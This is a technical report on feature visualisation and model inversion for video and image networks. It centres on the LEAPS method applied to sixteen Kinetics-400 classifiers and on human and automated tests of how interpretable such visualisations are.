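Now suppose a unit prefers speed v₀, and its activation falls off on either side as a(v) = A − c(v − v₀)². A large c means that the unit is choosy about speed. Maximising a(v) − λR over v gives

v* = v₀ / (1 + λχk²/2c)

The synthesised stripes therefore move more slowly than the unit's preferred speed whenever χ is above zero. The table below uses v₀ = 6 pixels per frame, with λ, k and c chosen so that λk²/2c = 1. The χ values are those Feichtenhofer and colleagues used. The last column is for a unit with the same preferred speed that is a fifth as selective.

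| Temporal penalty χ | Speed shown, choosy unit | Speed shown, less choosy unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

At χ = 1, one unit appears to prefer motion three times as fast as the other, although both prefer the same speed. The same could happen with units from two different networks, even if a researcher uses the same penalty for both. A unit that responds equally to every speed would appear to prefer stillness.

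Setting χ to zero doesn't solve the problem, because without a temporal penalty the optimiser can make every frame different if that raises the activation, whereas real videos change gradually. The result is flicker, the temporal equivalent of the static in images optimised without a penalty.

The same penalty works differently when the input is optical flow. Flow records velocity, so a background that slides steadily keeps the same flow values and incurs no penalty, however fast it moves. The penalty applies to changes in velocity at each position, including the change when an object arrives or leaves. This may explain why the billiards channel showed straight, steady motion under a strong penalty and an accelerating explosion without one. Both versions may activate the channel strongly, but the penalty influenced which one appeared.

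Feichtenhofer and colleagues synthesised inputs for each unit at several values of χ, which at least makes this effect visible. To show that a unit is insensitive to speed, a researcher would also need to compare its activation across those inputs, without subtracting the penalty. LEAPS, the method in *Leaping Into Memories*, gives the optimiser more guidance by using a real video's activations as a target.

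### Carrying image methods over to a 3D network

Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks by Learning Temporal Transformations*, applied activation maximisation to a 3D version of GoogLeNet trained to recognise 27 hand gestures. The synthesised videos contained patterns that were hard to relate to real objects, with little visible continuity from frame to frame. Gradient maps on real clips highlighted recognisable parts of the hand, but they didn't show what the network had learned about motion.

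Ras and colleagues point to the size of the search, since eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours contain about 1.2 million numbers, eight times as many as a single image. They also found that the network's first-layer filters hardly changed over time. They had started training from an image network, with a low learning rate, and they suspect that the video network could recognise the gestures mostly from the appearance of individual frames. If so, even a perfect visualisation method would have shown little motion.

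They instead built a network whose handling of motion is easier to interpret. Each 3D filter starts from one spatial filter, and the slice for each later frame is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the slice before. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter then needs 9 weights and 4 motion parameters for each of the two later frames, 17 numbers instead of 27. The parameters show directly what a filter does; one channel, for example, had learned to zoom out while moving up and to the left and turning anticlockwise. The GoogLeNet built this way was less accurate than the ordinary 3D version on the gestures (84.9% against 89.9%) but more accurate on UCF101 (63.7% against 58.7%).

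For this network, Ras and colleagues optimised a single image and repeated it to make a video. The results had more structure but were still uninterpretable. The extra values in a video therefore can't fully explain why the visualisations are hard to interpret, and the priors, the training or the choice of channels may also have contributed.

In their 2023 survey, Karim and Wildes discuss only two visualisation studies under the role of time in video models. One is by Feichtenhofer and colleagues, and the other is of a network that recognises actions before they finish. Both studies concern convolutional networks.

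## One synthesis method applied to sixteen video networks

In 2023 Stergiou and Deligiannis applied a single method, LEAPS (Learned Preconscious Synthesis), to both convolutional and transformer video networks. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They ran it on sixteen networks trained to recognise the 400 actions in Kinetics-400, of which seven are convolutional and nine use attention.

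LEAPS takes its name from priming in psychology, where a cue brings related memories to mind. The cue here is a stimulus video, a real clip of the target action. Optimisation starts from eight frames of noise and changes them until the network classifies them as the target action and its internal activations resemble those the stimulus produces. LEAPS is therefore a form of model inversion. Its target is a class output, which avoids having to choose equivalent units across networks.

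### The four terms of the objective

LEAPS looks for the video x* that minimises

L = L_class + L_prim + r(R_coh + R_feat)

where r sets the weight of the last two terms. The class loss L_class is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the target action.

The priming loss compares x* with the stimulus v at each of the network's N layers:

L_prim = (1/N) Σₗ λₗ d(μₗ(x*), μₗ(v))

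Here μₗ contains each channel's average activation in layer l, over all positions and frames. In a transformer, it contains the average of each entry of the token vector over all tokens. The weight λₗ falls steadily from the first layer to the last, for example from 1.0 to 0.3 in the 3D ResNet-50.

The distance d comes from the Jaccard vector similarity, which Fernando and Herath (2021) proposed in *Anticipating human actions by correlating past with the future*:

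JVS(a, b) = 2a·b / (a·a + b·b)

Unlike the more common cosine similarity, it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. If b points the same way as a but is twice as long, the cosine similarity is 1 and the JVS is 0.8. If b is ten times as long, the JVS falls to 0.2. The formula can also be rearranged as

1 − JVS(a, b) = ‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

which is the squared distance between the vectors, scaled by their sizes. As printed, the priming loss adds the similarity itself to a total that LEAPS minimises, which would push the two videos apart. The intended distance is presumably 1 − JVS or exp(−JVS), the version that Fernando and Herath use.

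This distance stays the same if both vectors are rotated together, so it doesn't matter whether a transformer's features line up with single entries of the token vector. But the averaging discards where and when a channel fires. A channel that fires once in four frames, (4, 0, 0, 0), has the same average as one that fires weakly throughout, (1, 1, 1, 1). Priming can therefore convey motion only through channels that respond to motion.

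The coherence term compares the last layer's activations z at pairs of moments s and t:

- if s and t are consecutive, the penalty is ‖zₛ − zₜ‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences;
- otherwise, the penalty is max(0, δ − ‖zₛ − zₜ‖₁), with δ = 1.

The first part favours smooth change, and the second discourages a static video. Suppose the layer holds a single number at each of four moments. The total penalty over all pairs is 3 for a static video, (0, 0, 0, 0), 1.5 for steady steps of 0.5, and 3 again for steps of 1. The penalty therefore favours a particular rate of change, in this example δ/2 per step.

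That rate is measured in activations, whose scale differs between networks, but Stergiou and Deligiannis used δ = 1 for all sixteen. In a layer with thousands of values, even slight changes add up to more than 1, so the second part of the penalty vanishes and only the preference for smoothness remains. This may be why applying the penalty to every layer gave almost static videos. Networks also differ in how many separate moments remain in the last layer, so the same penalty can constrain them to different degrees.

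The diversity term R_feat is DeepInversion's penalty, computed on the channel means and variances of a verifier network. X3D-S, a small 3D convolutional network, is the verifier for all sixteen networks. The term is meant to add features of the action that the one stimulus doesn't show.

### Results on the sixteen networks

Stergiou and Deligiannis report three scores. The first is how often the inverted network assigns its synthesised videos to the intended action, and the second is how often X3D-S assigns them to that action. The third is the Inception Score, which is high when a network makes confident predictions that vary from video to video. It is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the mean prediction, and with 400 classes it can range from 1 to 400.

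| Network | How it combines space and time | Own accuracy | X3D-S accuracy | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | Full 3D convolution | 86.7% | 68.5% | 9.0 |
| (2+1)D ResNet-50 | Factorised convolution | 78.0% | 65.2% | 6.4 |
| CSN ResNet-50 | Channel-separated convolution | 88.3% | 71.6% | 9.7 |
| X3D-XS | Compact 3D convolution | 86.2% | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| X3D-S | Compact 3D convolution | 87.0% | 87.0% | 10.4 |
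| X3D-M | Compact 3D convolution | 90.3% | 82.5% | 11.4 |
| X3D-L | Compact 3D convolution | 90.8% | 83.7% | 11.9 |
| TimeSformer | Divided attention | 83.6% | 69.7% | 7.5 |
| Video Swin-T | Windowed attention | 85.7% | 71.9% | 8.5 |
| Video Swin-S | Windowed attention | 86.2% | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Video Swin-B | Windowed attention | 87.4% | 74.3% | 9.8 |
| MViTv2-S | Multiscale attention | 85.1% | 72.4% | 8.7 |
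| MViTv2-B | Multiscale attention | 85.9% | 73.1% | 9.3 |
| rev-MViT-B | Reversible multiscale attention | 82.5% | 67.3% | 7.1 |
| UniFormerV2-B | Image transformer with video blocks | 87.1% | 75.4% | 9.1 |
| UniFormerV2-L | Image transformer with video blocks | 88.3% | 76.2% | 9.6 |

For X3D-S the two accuracies are the same because the network is its own verifier.

Older methods did far worse. Plain activation maximisation, extended to video, reached 41.4% on the 3D ResNet-50, 33.2% on X3D-M and 25.6% on Video Swin-B. X3D-S recognised at most 5.8% of those videos. A video version of DeepDream, which uses a class loss with simple smoothness and size penalties, scored even lower on all three networks.

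The order of the networks also changed with the method. Activation maximisation scored almost 16 points higher on the 3D ResNet-50 than on Video Swin-B, but with LEAPS, Video Swin-B was 0.7 points ahead. The larger gap mostly reflected that activation maximisation suited the ResNet better, though testing only that method could easily have led someone to conclude that transformers are harder to visualise.

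An Inception Score of 9.0 is surprisingly low for a network that classifies 86.7% of the videos correctly. If all 400 actions are equally common, that score means a typical prediction is as spread out as an even guess among 44 actions. The network may often rank the right action first without much confidence, or the researchers may have computed the score on small groups of videos, which lowers the maximum. Each network's score also comes from its own predictions, so the table compares sixteen sets of videos that were each scored by a different network. The 3D ResNet-50 scores 9.7 in the paper's test of input sizes but 9.0 elsewhere with the same setting, so differences of less than a point probably mean little.

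Accuracy has a similar problem, because some networks may classify synthesised videos as the intended class more readily than others. *UniFormerV2* (2022) reports that the base version of its network correctly classifies 85.2% to 85.6% of real Kinetics-400 clips. For LEAPS's synthesised videos, the figure was 87.1%. Bertasius and colleagues' divided-attention network, the design behind TimeSformer, scored 78.0% on real clips and 83.6% on synthesised ones. Since both networks scored higher on the synthesised videos, a high score doesn't mean that those videos look real.

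### What the videos show

The paper's supplement shows videos synthesised for four actions from each of the sixteen networks. Stergiou and Deligiannis found no significant differences between networks in the objects and people that appeared. For actions defined by an object, such as juggling balls, dribbling a basketball or playing the trumpet, every network's video showed both the object and someone using it. The juggled balls mostly flew upwards, and the basketballs bounced beside the player. For "baby crawling", which involves no particular object, the videos focused on the baby.

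Judging by eye, the researchers found more distinct shapes in the videos from X3D, Swin and MViTv2 than in those from the 3D and (2+1)D ResNet-50. They attribute this difference to model capacity.

For one action, aerobics, they also measured how much consecutive frames differed, using features from Video Swin-B. The synthesised video had fast and slow passages, and its frame differences followed a similar trend to those of the stimulus. This suggests that the video avoided the flicker or stillness that simpler temporal penalties can cause. But it's a single example, and some of the pacing may have come from the stimulus.

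High class accuracy doesn't show that motion matters either, since a network can recognise most Kinetics-400 clips without relating one frame to another. *NEvo* (2026), which synthesises videos to drive predicted activity in parts of the human brain, compares each video with its first frame held still. Applying the same control to LEAPS would show how much of each class score depends on motion.

### Comparing convolution with attention

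The seven convolutional networks have an average own accuracy of 86.8%, and the nine with attention average 85.8%. This report calculates these averages, and the other group comparisons below, from the paper's results for each network. The one-point gap is much smaller than the differences among the convolutional networks. Even the three built on ResNet-50 range from 78.0% to 88.3%.

The gap also depends on which networks are in the sample. Removing the (2+1)D network raises the convolutional average to 88.2% and widens the lead to 2.5 points, while removing the four X3D networks lowers the convolutional average to 84.3%, below the attention average. Neither selection is more correct, and nothing in the data suggests a general advantage for convolution.

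Stergiou and Deligiannis also tested the method without one or both regularisers, so we can check whether the gap is stable. The X3D-S columns below exclude X3D-S's own videos.

| Objective | Own accuracy: convolution | Own accuracy: attention | X3D-S accuracy: convolution | X3D-S accuracy: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming alone | 69.6% | 69.6% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Priming and coherence | 74.2% | 73.4% | 61.1% | 62.4% |
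| Priming and diversity | 77.0% | 74.6% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| Full method | 86.8% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 72.6% |

With priming alone, the convolutional and attention-based networks classify their own visualisations equally accurately. When X3D-S classifies the visualisations, those from attention-based networks score slightly higher with either regulariser and slightly lower with both. A real difference between the architectures would probably not reverse this easily.

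The (2+1)D network's low score is harder to dismiss, since it was the lowest of all sixteen even with priming alone. Its gap to the 3D ResNet-50 grew from 4.1 points with priming alone to 8.7 with the full method. A factorised layer can represent fewer combinations of movements, which might make its videos harder to synthesise. But the channel-separated ResNet-50 also splits up its convolutions and scored higher than the full 3D version, so splitting alone can't explain the low score. Nobody has ruled out that the three networks were also trained differently.

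TimeSformer gained the most from the coherence term, which raised its own accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1%. X3D-XS and X3D-S, which have no attention layers, each gained more than 7 points, so TimeSformer's gain may not come from the way divided attention handles time.

### A convolutional verifier for every network

X3D-S helps shape the synthesised videos and is then used to evaluate them. It also shares a design with three of the other networks, so videos that suit X3D-S might suit them too.

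Some of the results support this. Adding the diversity term to priming raised the Inception Score by 3.3 to 3.7 for the four X3D networks and by 0.6 to 1.8 for the other twelve. It also raised own accuracy by 7.7 to 11.5 points for X3D and by 3.5 to 7.0 points for the others.

But X3D's advantage mostly disappears when the coherence term is already in place. Adding the diversity term then raises the Inception Score by 4.2 to 5.4 for the X3D networks and by 2.9 to 4.9 for the others, and the X3D networks gain no more than the others in own accuracy. For most networks, the two regularisers together help far more than the sum of their separate gains. Video Swin-B's Inception Score, for example, starts at 4.4 and rises by 1.0 with coherence alone, 0.9 with diversity alone and 5.4 with both.

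The bias towards X3D is clearer when X3D-S classifies the videos. Compared with priming alone, the full method raised X3D-S's accuracy by 23 to 25 points on videos from the three other X3D networks, and by 15 to 20 points on videos from networks outside the family. On videos from X3D-XS, its accuracy rose from 51.9%, lower than for most of the transformers, to 76.4%, higher than for any network outside the X3D family.

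X3D-S provides a fairer test of the videos made without the diversity term, because it has no part in their synthesis. For each of the other fifteen networks, it recognised between 49.5% and 60.4% of the videos made with priming alone, compared with 0.25% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that LEAPS puts recognisable content into videos from every design it was tried on, but it is less certain that the content came from the networks.

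### What the stimulus supplies

All sixteen networks received the same clip for each action in the supplement. If the clip showed a man juggling three balls outdoors, the synthesis method would push every network towards the activations produced by that scene. Similar objects and people in the results could mean that the networks learned similar features, or just that they all received the same clip.

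An experiment on how many layers to prime shows how much the result depends on the stimulus. Stergiou and Deligiannis matched only the earliest layers, then gradually included later ones:

| Layers primed | 3D ResNet-50: own accuracy | X3D-M: own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| First 40% | 23.4% | 18.3% |
| First 60% | 41.8% | 32.6% |
| First 80% | 69.3% | 55.0% |
| All | 86.7% | 90.3% |

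Priming only the early layers was worse than activation maximisation, which reached 41.4% and 33.2% on these networks with no stimulus at all. The class loss evidently can't do much unless the stimulus also guides the late layers. (The researchers may also have kept settings that suited full priming, which would make the shorter versions look worse than necessary.)

The late layers matter so much partly because priming the last layer matches the channel averages from which a ResNet-50 computes its class scores, which is also why VITAL scored so highly on ResNet-50. TimeSformer classifies from its class token, so matching averages over patches affects its class scores less directly. This could account for some of the 3-point gap between TimeSformer and the 3D ResNet-50, even if the two have learned the same things.

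Own accuracy also depends on the choice of distance. When cosine similarity replaced JVS, it fell from 90.3% to 78.9% on X3D-M and from 87.4% to 69.2% on Video Swin-B. X3D-M's lead over Video Swin-B therefore grew from 2.9 points to 9.7, although neither network had changed. Stergiou and Deligiannis attribute the general drop to the fact that cosine similarity ignores how strong the activations are.

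The synthesised videos contain details that are not in the stimulus. Most of the instrument is hidden in the trumpet clip, and Stergiou and Deligiannis cite the synthesised trumpets as evidence that LEAPS produces features of the class. Repeated runs on MViTv2 with the same bartending clip also gave videos in visibly different styles. In both cases, though, the additions could have come from the verifier, which had learned from Kinetics what trumpets and bars look like.

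A cleaner test would prime each network with several clips of the same action and keep only what appears every time. Another would pair a clip of one action with the class loss for a different action. If two networks' videos then differed, the shared clip couldn't be the reason.

### Input size, settings, capacity and pretraining

Most of the sixteen networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, so LEAPS resizes its video of eight 224 × 224 frames before each pass through them. Some networks therefore receive a shrunken or stretched version of what the viewer sees, and the gradient has to pass back through the resizing.

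Stergiou and Deligiannis tested the effect of input size on two networks that accept any size. Reducing the frames to 182 × 182 pixels lowered own accuracy by 2.4 points on the 3D ResNet-50 and 2.6 points on the (2+1)D version. Doubling the number of frames raised it by half a point or less. The drop from reducing the resolution was more than twice the average difference between convolution and attention.

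X3D-XS, X3D-S and X3D-M have the same layers and differ in the length and resolution of the clips they take. Their own accuracies are 86.2%, 87.0% and 90.3%, so networks with identical architectures can differ by about 4 points.

These three also complicate the explanation based on capacity. Stergiou and Deligiannis count X3D among the higher-capacity models with more detailed videos, but X3D-M has fewer than 4 million parameters, while a 3D ResNet-50 has tens of millions, so capacity can't mean the number of parameters here. Input resolution or architectural similarity to the verifier might explain the extra detail. The evidence for an effect of size is better within the transformer families. The larger versions of Swin, MViTv2 and UniFormerV2 scored higher than the smaller ones on all three measures, although the gains in own accuracy were only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

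Tuning also differed between networks, as each had its own first-layer weight, last-layer weight and r. This is arguably fairer than using one setting for all of them, which would favour the networks it happened to suit. But the search may not have gone low enough, since nine of the sixteen networks ended up with the smallest r available, 0.001, and ten with the smallest last-layer weight, 0.1.

It is also unclear how heavily priming was weighted in each network. Stergiou and Deligiannis say the final loss was higher in larger models because they have more layers to prime. The printed formula divides by the number of layers, which should largely remove that effect. If the code instead sums the layers' priming losses without dividing, priming outweighs the class loss by more in deep networks than in shallow ones.

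Pretraining is the hardest of these differences to check. Stergiou and Deligiannis describe the sixteen networks as official versions trained on Kinetics-400, but don't list the data used for pretraining. At least two of the networks were probably pretrained extensively. The main Kinetics-400 models in *UniFormerV2* start from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and are then trained on about 660,000 video clips before the final training. Bertasius and colleagues also started from a pretrained image transformer. Leaving out the UniFormerV2 networks lowers the attention average from 85.8% to 85.2%. The exact checkpoint is unconfirmed for most of the others, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training data.

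### How far LEAPS is independent of architecture

Stergiou and Deligiannis describe LEAPS as "architecture-independent" and say it works on convolutional networks and transformers without modification. This holds up well as a description of where the method runs. They rearranged the transformers' tokens into a grid for the coherence term, resized some inputs and tuned three numbers, but kept the same objective. The lowest own accuracy was 78.0%, far above the older methods' results on the three networks used for comparison.

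The results don't support attributing every difference between the videos to the networks, because LEAPS doesn't treat every architecture alike. Priming affects the class score more directly in some networks than in others, and the verifier resembles some networks more closely than others. The coherence term also depends on the scale of each network's activations.

The paper also says that LEAPS needs no prior knowledge of the training data. LEAPS doesn't need the training videos, but its stimulus is a clip from the Kinetics-400 validation set, and the verifier's stored averages come from its own training on Kinetics. Someone inverting a network trained on surgical videos, for example, would need a suitable clip and verifier.

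Stergiou and Deligiannis emphasise that their method is limited by the verifier's need for batch normalisation. They suggest either dropping the diversity term, which lowers own accuracy by 10.5 to 16.3 points depending on the network, or averaging the activations of several stimulus videos. On the 3D ResNet-50 and X3D-M, using a few stimuli with no regularisers came close to the full method's accuracy on the actions they tested. They also made pizza videos from MViTv2-B without a verifier, by averaging 10 and 100 clips.

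Averaging many clips seems the better remedy when comparing architectures. It removes the convolutional verifier, and accidental details of any one clip should fade as more clips are added. Features common to the clips would remain, including any that the network doesn't use to recognise the action.

### Later work

Methods from 2025 can invert models without a convolutional verifier. Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, inverted vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text. They recorded the mean and variance of activations in the model's own vision transformer on real images of the target, then matched a synthesised image to those statistics. On a model built on LLaMA3-8B, adding this term raised the CLIP score, which measures how well the image fits its label, from 21.8 to 26.6. Further priors raised it to 29.4. They tuned the settings once and reused them throughout.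 *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) similarly computes statistics from real data to invert CLIP. With this approach, the images synthesised for each network are matched to that network's own statistics instead of X3D-S's, which would be a fairer basis for comparing architectures.

Jain and Stergiou's method can take its statistics from generated images instead of real ones. Either way, the reference images show the target, so some of what appears in the result may come from them, as it may from LEAPS's stimulus.

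Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of sixteen video networks. *TRANSPORTER* (Stergiou, 2026) describes LEAPS as the only earlier method to directly address visual explanations for video models. It tests LEAPS on three vision-language models that can describe videos, with poor results. For the word "walk", the synthesised video contained only an abstract shape. On VideoLLaMA 3, LEAPS had a CLIP score of 16.7, above a video version of MACO (14.2) and activation maximisation (9.5) but far below the paper's new method (35.4).

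This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, because a model that writes text is a very different target from a classifier with 400 outputs, but it limits how broadly "architecture-independent" applies. It also provides little evidence about convolution versus attention, since the vision encoders listed in the supplement to *TRANSPORTER* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, are all closely related transformers.

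*TRANSPORTER* gets its clear videos from Wan2.2, an existing video generator. It learns to translate between the generator's internal representation and the vision-language model's. For a pair of words such as "red" and "blue", it then learns a direction that changes the generated video, scaled by how much the vision-language model's word scores change. In one test, a video of a woman shouting at a man was meant to become one of a man shouting at a woman, but the videos for two of the models failed to show the swap. The paper attributes this to the vision-language models, but, as with other learned generators, the generator or the learned translation could equally have failed.

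## Measuring whether a visualisation explains a network

A good CLIP score or class accuracy means that some network recognises a synthesised image. Neither measures whether a person can work out from the image what the unit responds to. Researchers test this by asking people to predict how the unit will respond to inputs they haven't seen.

### The prediction test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test for channels in InceptionV1. A participant studies up to nine reference images that activate a channel strongly, often alongside others that activate it very little. The participant then sees two new photographs, one with very high activation and one with very low activation, and has to pick the one with the higher activation. The reference images are either real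 photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

Guessing gives a score of 50%. People scored 82% with synthesised images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. By this estimate, people knew the answer 64% of the time with synthesised images and 84% with photographs.

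People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored slightly higher on channels that looked easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant, so hand-picking channels within InceptionV1 may matter less than critics feared. When participants saw one reference image instead of nine, their scores fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

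Photographs have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs, so people can match them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues chose this set-up deliberately, because in practice people want explanations about natural images.

### Hiding part of a photograph

Someone can pass this test without knowing exactly what a channel detects. If the reference images all contain dogs, choosing the photograph with a dog will usually be correct, whether the channel responds to ears, fur or whole dogs. Synthesised images should help distinguish these possibilities, because in principle they contain only what excites the channel.

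Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this, again on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel, made two copies, and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

People scored 60% with no reference images and 67% or 68% with synthesised images (the paper gives both figures). They scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred except for one important patch. Only the group with no reference images differed significantly from the others.

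A participant who knew nothing about the channel could score 63% by always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. Participants who saw the synthesised images scored only 4 or 5 points more than these simple rules, even on the network that researchers had tuned the method for. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gain, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

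### Are vision transformers harder to interpret?

Two studies from 2023 seem to disagree about this.

Fel and colleagues used the hidden-square test to evaluate MACO on VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. The units were 19 class outputs, such as peacock and broccoli. After excluding 17 people who did significantly worse than chance, they had 174 participants in four groups. One group saw Fourier images, one saw MACO images, one saw MACO images with a mask hiding the parts that optimisation barely changed, and one saw no visualisations. Everyone answered questions about all three networks.

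The differences are in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. ViT scored 0.49 lower than ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than VGG16, and both differences were highly significant. If people were right 70% of the time on ResNet50, a drop of 0.49 would mean they were right 59% of the time on ViT.

Compared with no visualisations, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. Fourier images made no statistically significant difference, but the reported differences imply that they raised the log-odds by 0.26. The 2021 improvement from 60% to 67% or 68% is a rise of 0.30 to 0.35 in log-odds. The two studies may therefore have found a similar small benefit, although it was statistically significant only in the earlier one.

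The other study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used Borowski and colleagues' original test on 767 hidden units from nine networks. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) to ConvNeXt-B and included two ViT-B models, one trained on ImageNet and one trained like CLIP.

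The study counted a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks as relevant in practice, and found no such differences. With photographs as reference images, every network scored about 80%. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old, and ConvNeXt and the ViTs did somewhat worse.

| | Fel and colleagues | Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel |
|---|---|---|
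| Networks | VGG16, ResNet50, one ViT | Nine, including two ViTs |
| Units | Class outputs | Hidden units |
| Choice | One photograph with different parts hidden | Two different photographs |
| Reference images for ViT | MACO, Fourier or none | Photographs only |
| Result for ViT | Significantly harder | No practically relevant difference |

The fourth row removes most of the conflict. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people can interpret the ViTs' feed-forward neurons from photographs about as well as they can interpret convolutional channels. They made no synthesised images for the ViTs, so they didn't test whether feature visualisation works as well on a transformer.

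Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left out the ViTs because they regard the available method, by Ghiasi and colleagues, as in effect a random search for images that activate the unit. The method adds large-scale noise to the image during optimisation, and when Zimmermann and colleagues removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. Their worry is reasonable, but the noise can't produce recognisable pictures by itself, since Ghiasi and colleagues used the same procedure on queries and keys and got static.

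For each of the seven convolutional networks, people did worse with synthesised images than with photographs. The networks also differed more from one another with synthesised images. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples did significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet, and the researchers call its improvement over the ordinary ResNet-50 substantial. The finding of no relevant differences between networks is therefore better supported for photographs than for synthesised images.

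The researchers searched for settings separately for each unit, which made the settings fairer than in most comparisons. Every synthesised image had to activate its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph did.

### What the ViT result in the MACO study means

Fel and colleagues' result is about synthesised images, but it doesn't quite show that ViT's visualisations are less informative. Suppose people score 65% on ResNet50 and 55% on ViT without visualisations, and MACO raises both scores by 15 points. ViT would be harder to predict overall, but the visualisations would have helped equally. To tell whether one network's visualisations are more informative, we need to compare the improvements.

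The published analysis instead estimates one ViT effect across all four groups, including the people who saw no visualisations, and assumes that each kind of visualisation helps by the same amount (in log-odds) on every network. The researchers also fitted a model that lets the benefit vary between networks, but kept the simpler one. The two models almost tied on AIC, a score that weighs fit against complexity (11,481 for the simpler model and 11,482 for the other, where lower is better), so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the benefit varies.

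The difficulty of the pairs could easily differ between networks. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues positioned the squares as in the 2021 study, and participants who saw no visualisations still scored 83%, because the harmless square often covered only background. They then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. If such a change can make the task much harder, so can differences in which parts of a photograph the networks rely on, and ViT's pairs may just have been harder.

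### People's ratings of VITAL

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images rather than predict activations. Participants rated how well class images matched a given word and how well images of hidden units matched the photograph patches that activate those units most. They also described some class images in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL did best in all three parts, and its median similarity for the descriptions was more than 0.2 above the other methods'.

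The free descriptions are the best evidence, because participants had no hints about the answer. The second part favours VITAL. To build an image of a hidden unit, VITAL matches the activations of patches, and participants then compared the image with the same kind of patches. An image could score well by resembling those patches, including the parts that have no effect on the unit.

The paper's appendix adds a prediction study with 42 people and 13 ResNet50 units. For class outputs, VITAL and DeepInversion scored 100%, MACO 93% and Fourier 90%. These percentages fit 42 answers per method, which would mean MACO's score reflects three wrong answers. For hidden units, VITAL scored 95%, MACO 89% and Fourier 87%. Görgün and colleagues report no scores for people who saw no visualisations, though such people scored 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot. The study also can't be used to compare architectures,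 since all the units came from one convolutional network.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

The nine-network study cost about $12,000 in participant payments, which is why nobody has run it on hundreds of networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

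Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of reference images E. E₊ contains the images that activate the unit strongly and E₋ those that activate it weakly. For each of the two test images, they compute

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

and the estimated chance of a right answer is

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

Here q₊ is the high-activation image, q₋ is the low-activation image, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and α controls how far p moves from 0.5 for a given bracket value. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. Suppose q₊ has similarity 0.6 to the strong set and 0.4 to the weak set, while q₋ has 0.4 and 0.5. The two differences are 0.2 and −0.1, so the bracket equals 0.3. The paper gives α = 0.16, but multiplying the bracket by 0.16 could never produce the scores near 1 that it reports. The code presumably divides by 0.16,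 which would make p about 0.87 in this example.

The score correlates closely with the human results, at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human answers limits any score's correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used it to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then tested those units on 236 new participants. The participants found the "easy" units easier than random ones and the "hard" units harder. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers made these predictions before collecting the human answers.

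They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Interpretability fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. It also fell as accuracy rose during training, when the architecture stays the same, so changes in architecture alone can't explain the lower scores of newer, more accurate networks.

This is by far the largest comparison of its kind, but its reference images are photographs, so it measures how interpretable units are, not how good their visualisations are. The method can also score synthesised images. The choice of units is also a problem for comparing transformers with convolutional networks. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a web page that presents the results, describes the units for vision transformers as coming from linear layers "in each attention head" and says this follows the 2023 study, but that study used feed-forward layers.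 If the page is right about the layers, the transformers' scores come from units like queries and keys, whose axes are arbitrary. The page also reports that linear and convolutional layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers, so a network's average depends partly on which types of layer the researchers included.

### Recognition by other networks

Fel and colleagues also evaluated MACO without people, by giving its class images to six other classifiers. If a classifier recognises a peacock in an image synthesised from a different network, the image probably contains some features of a peacock, not just a quirk of the network it came from. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly, with MACO first and the Fourier method second.

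| Judge | ResNet50V2 images | FlexiViT images | ViT images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 93 / 36 | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 |
| VGG16 | 90 / 20 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 |
| Xception | 97 / 64 | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 |
| EfficientNet | 82 / 21 | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 |
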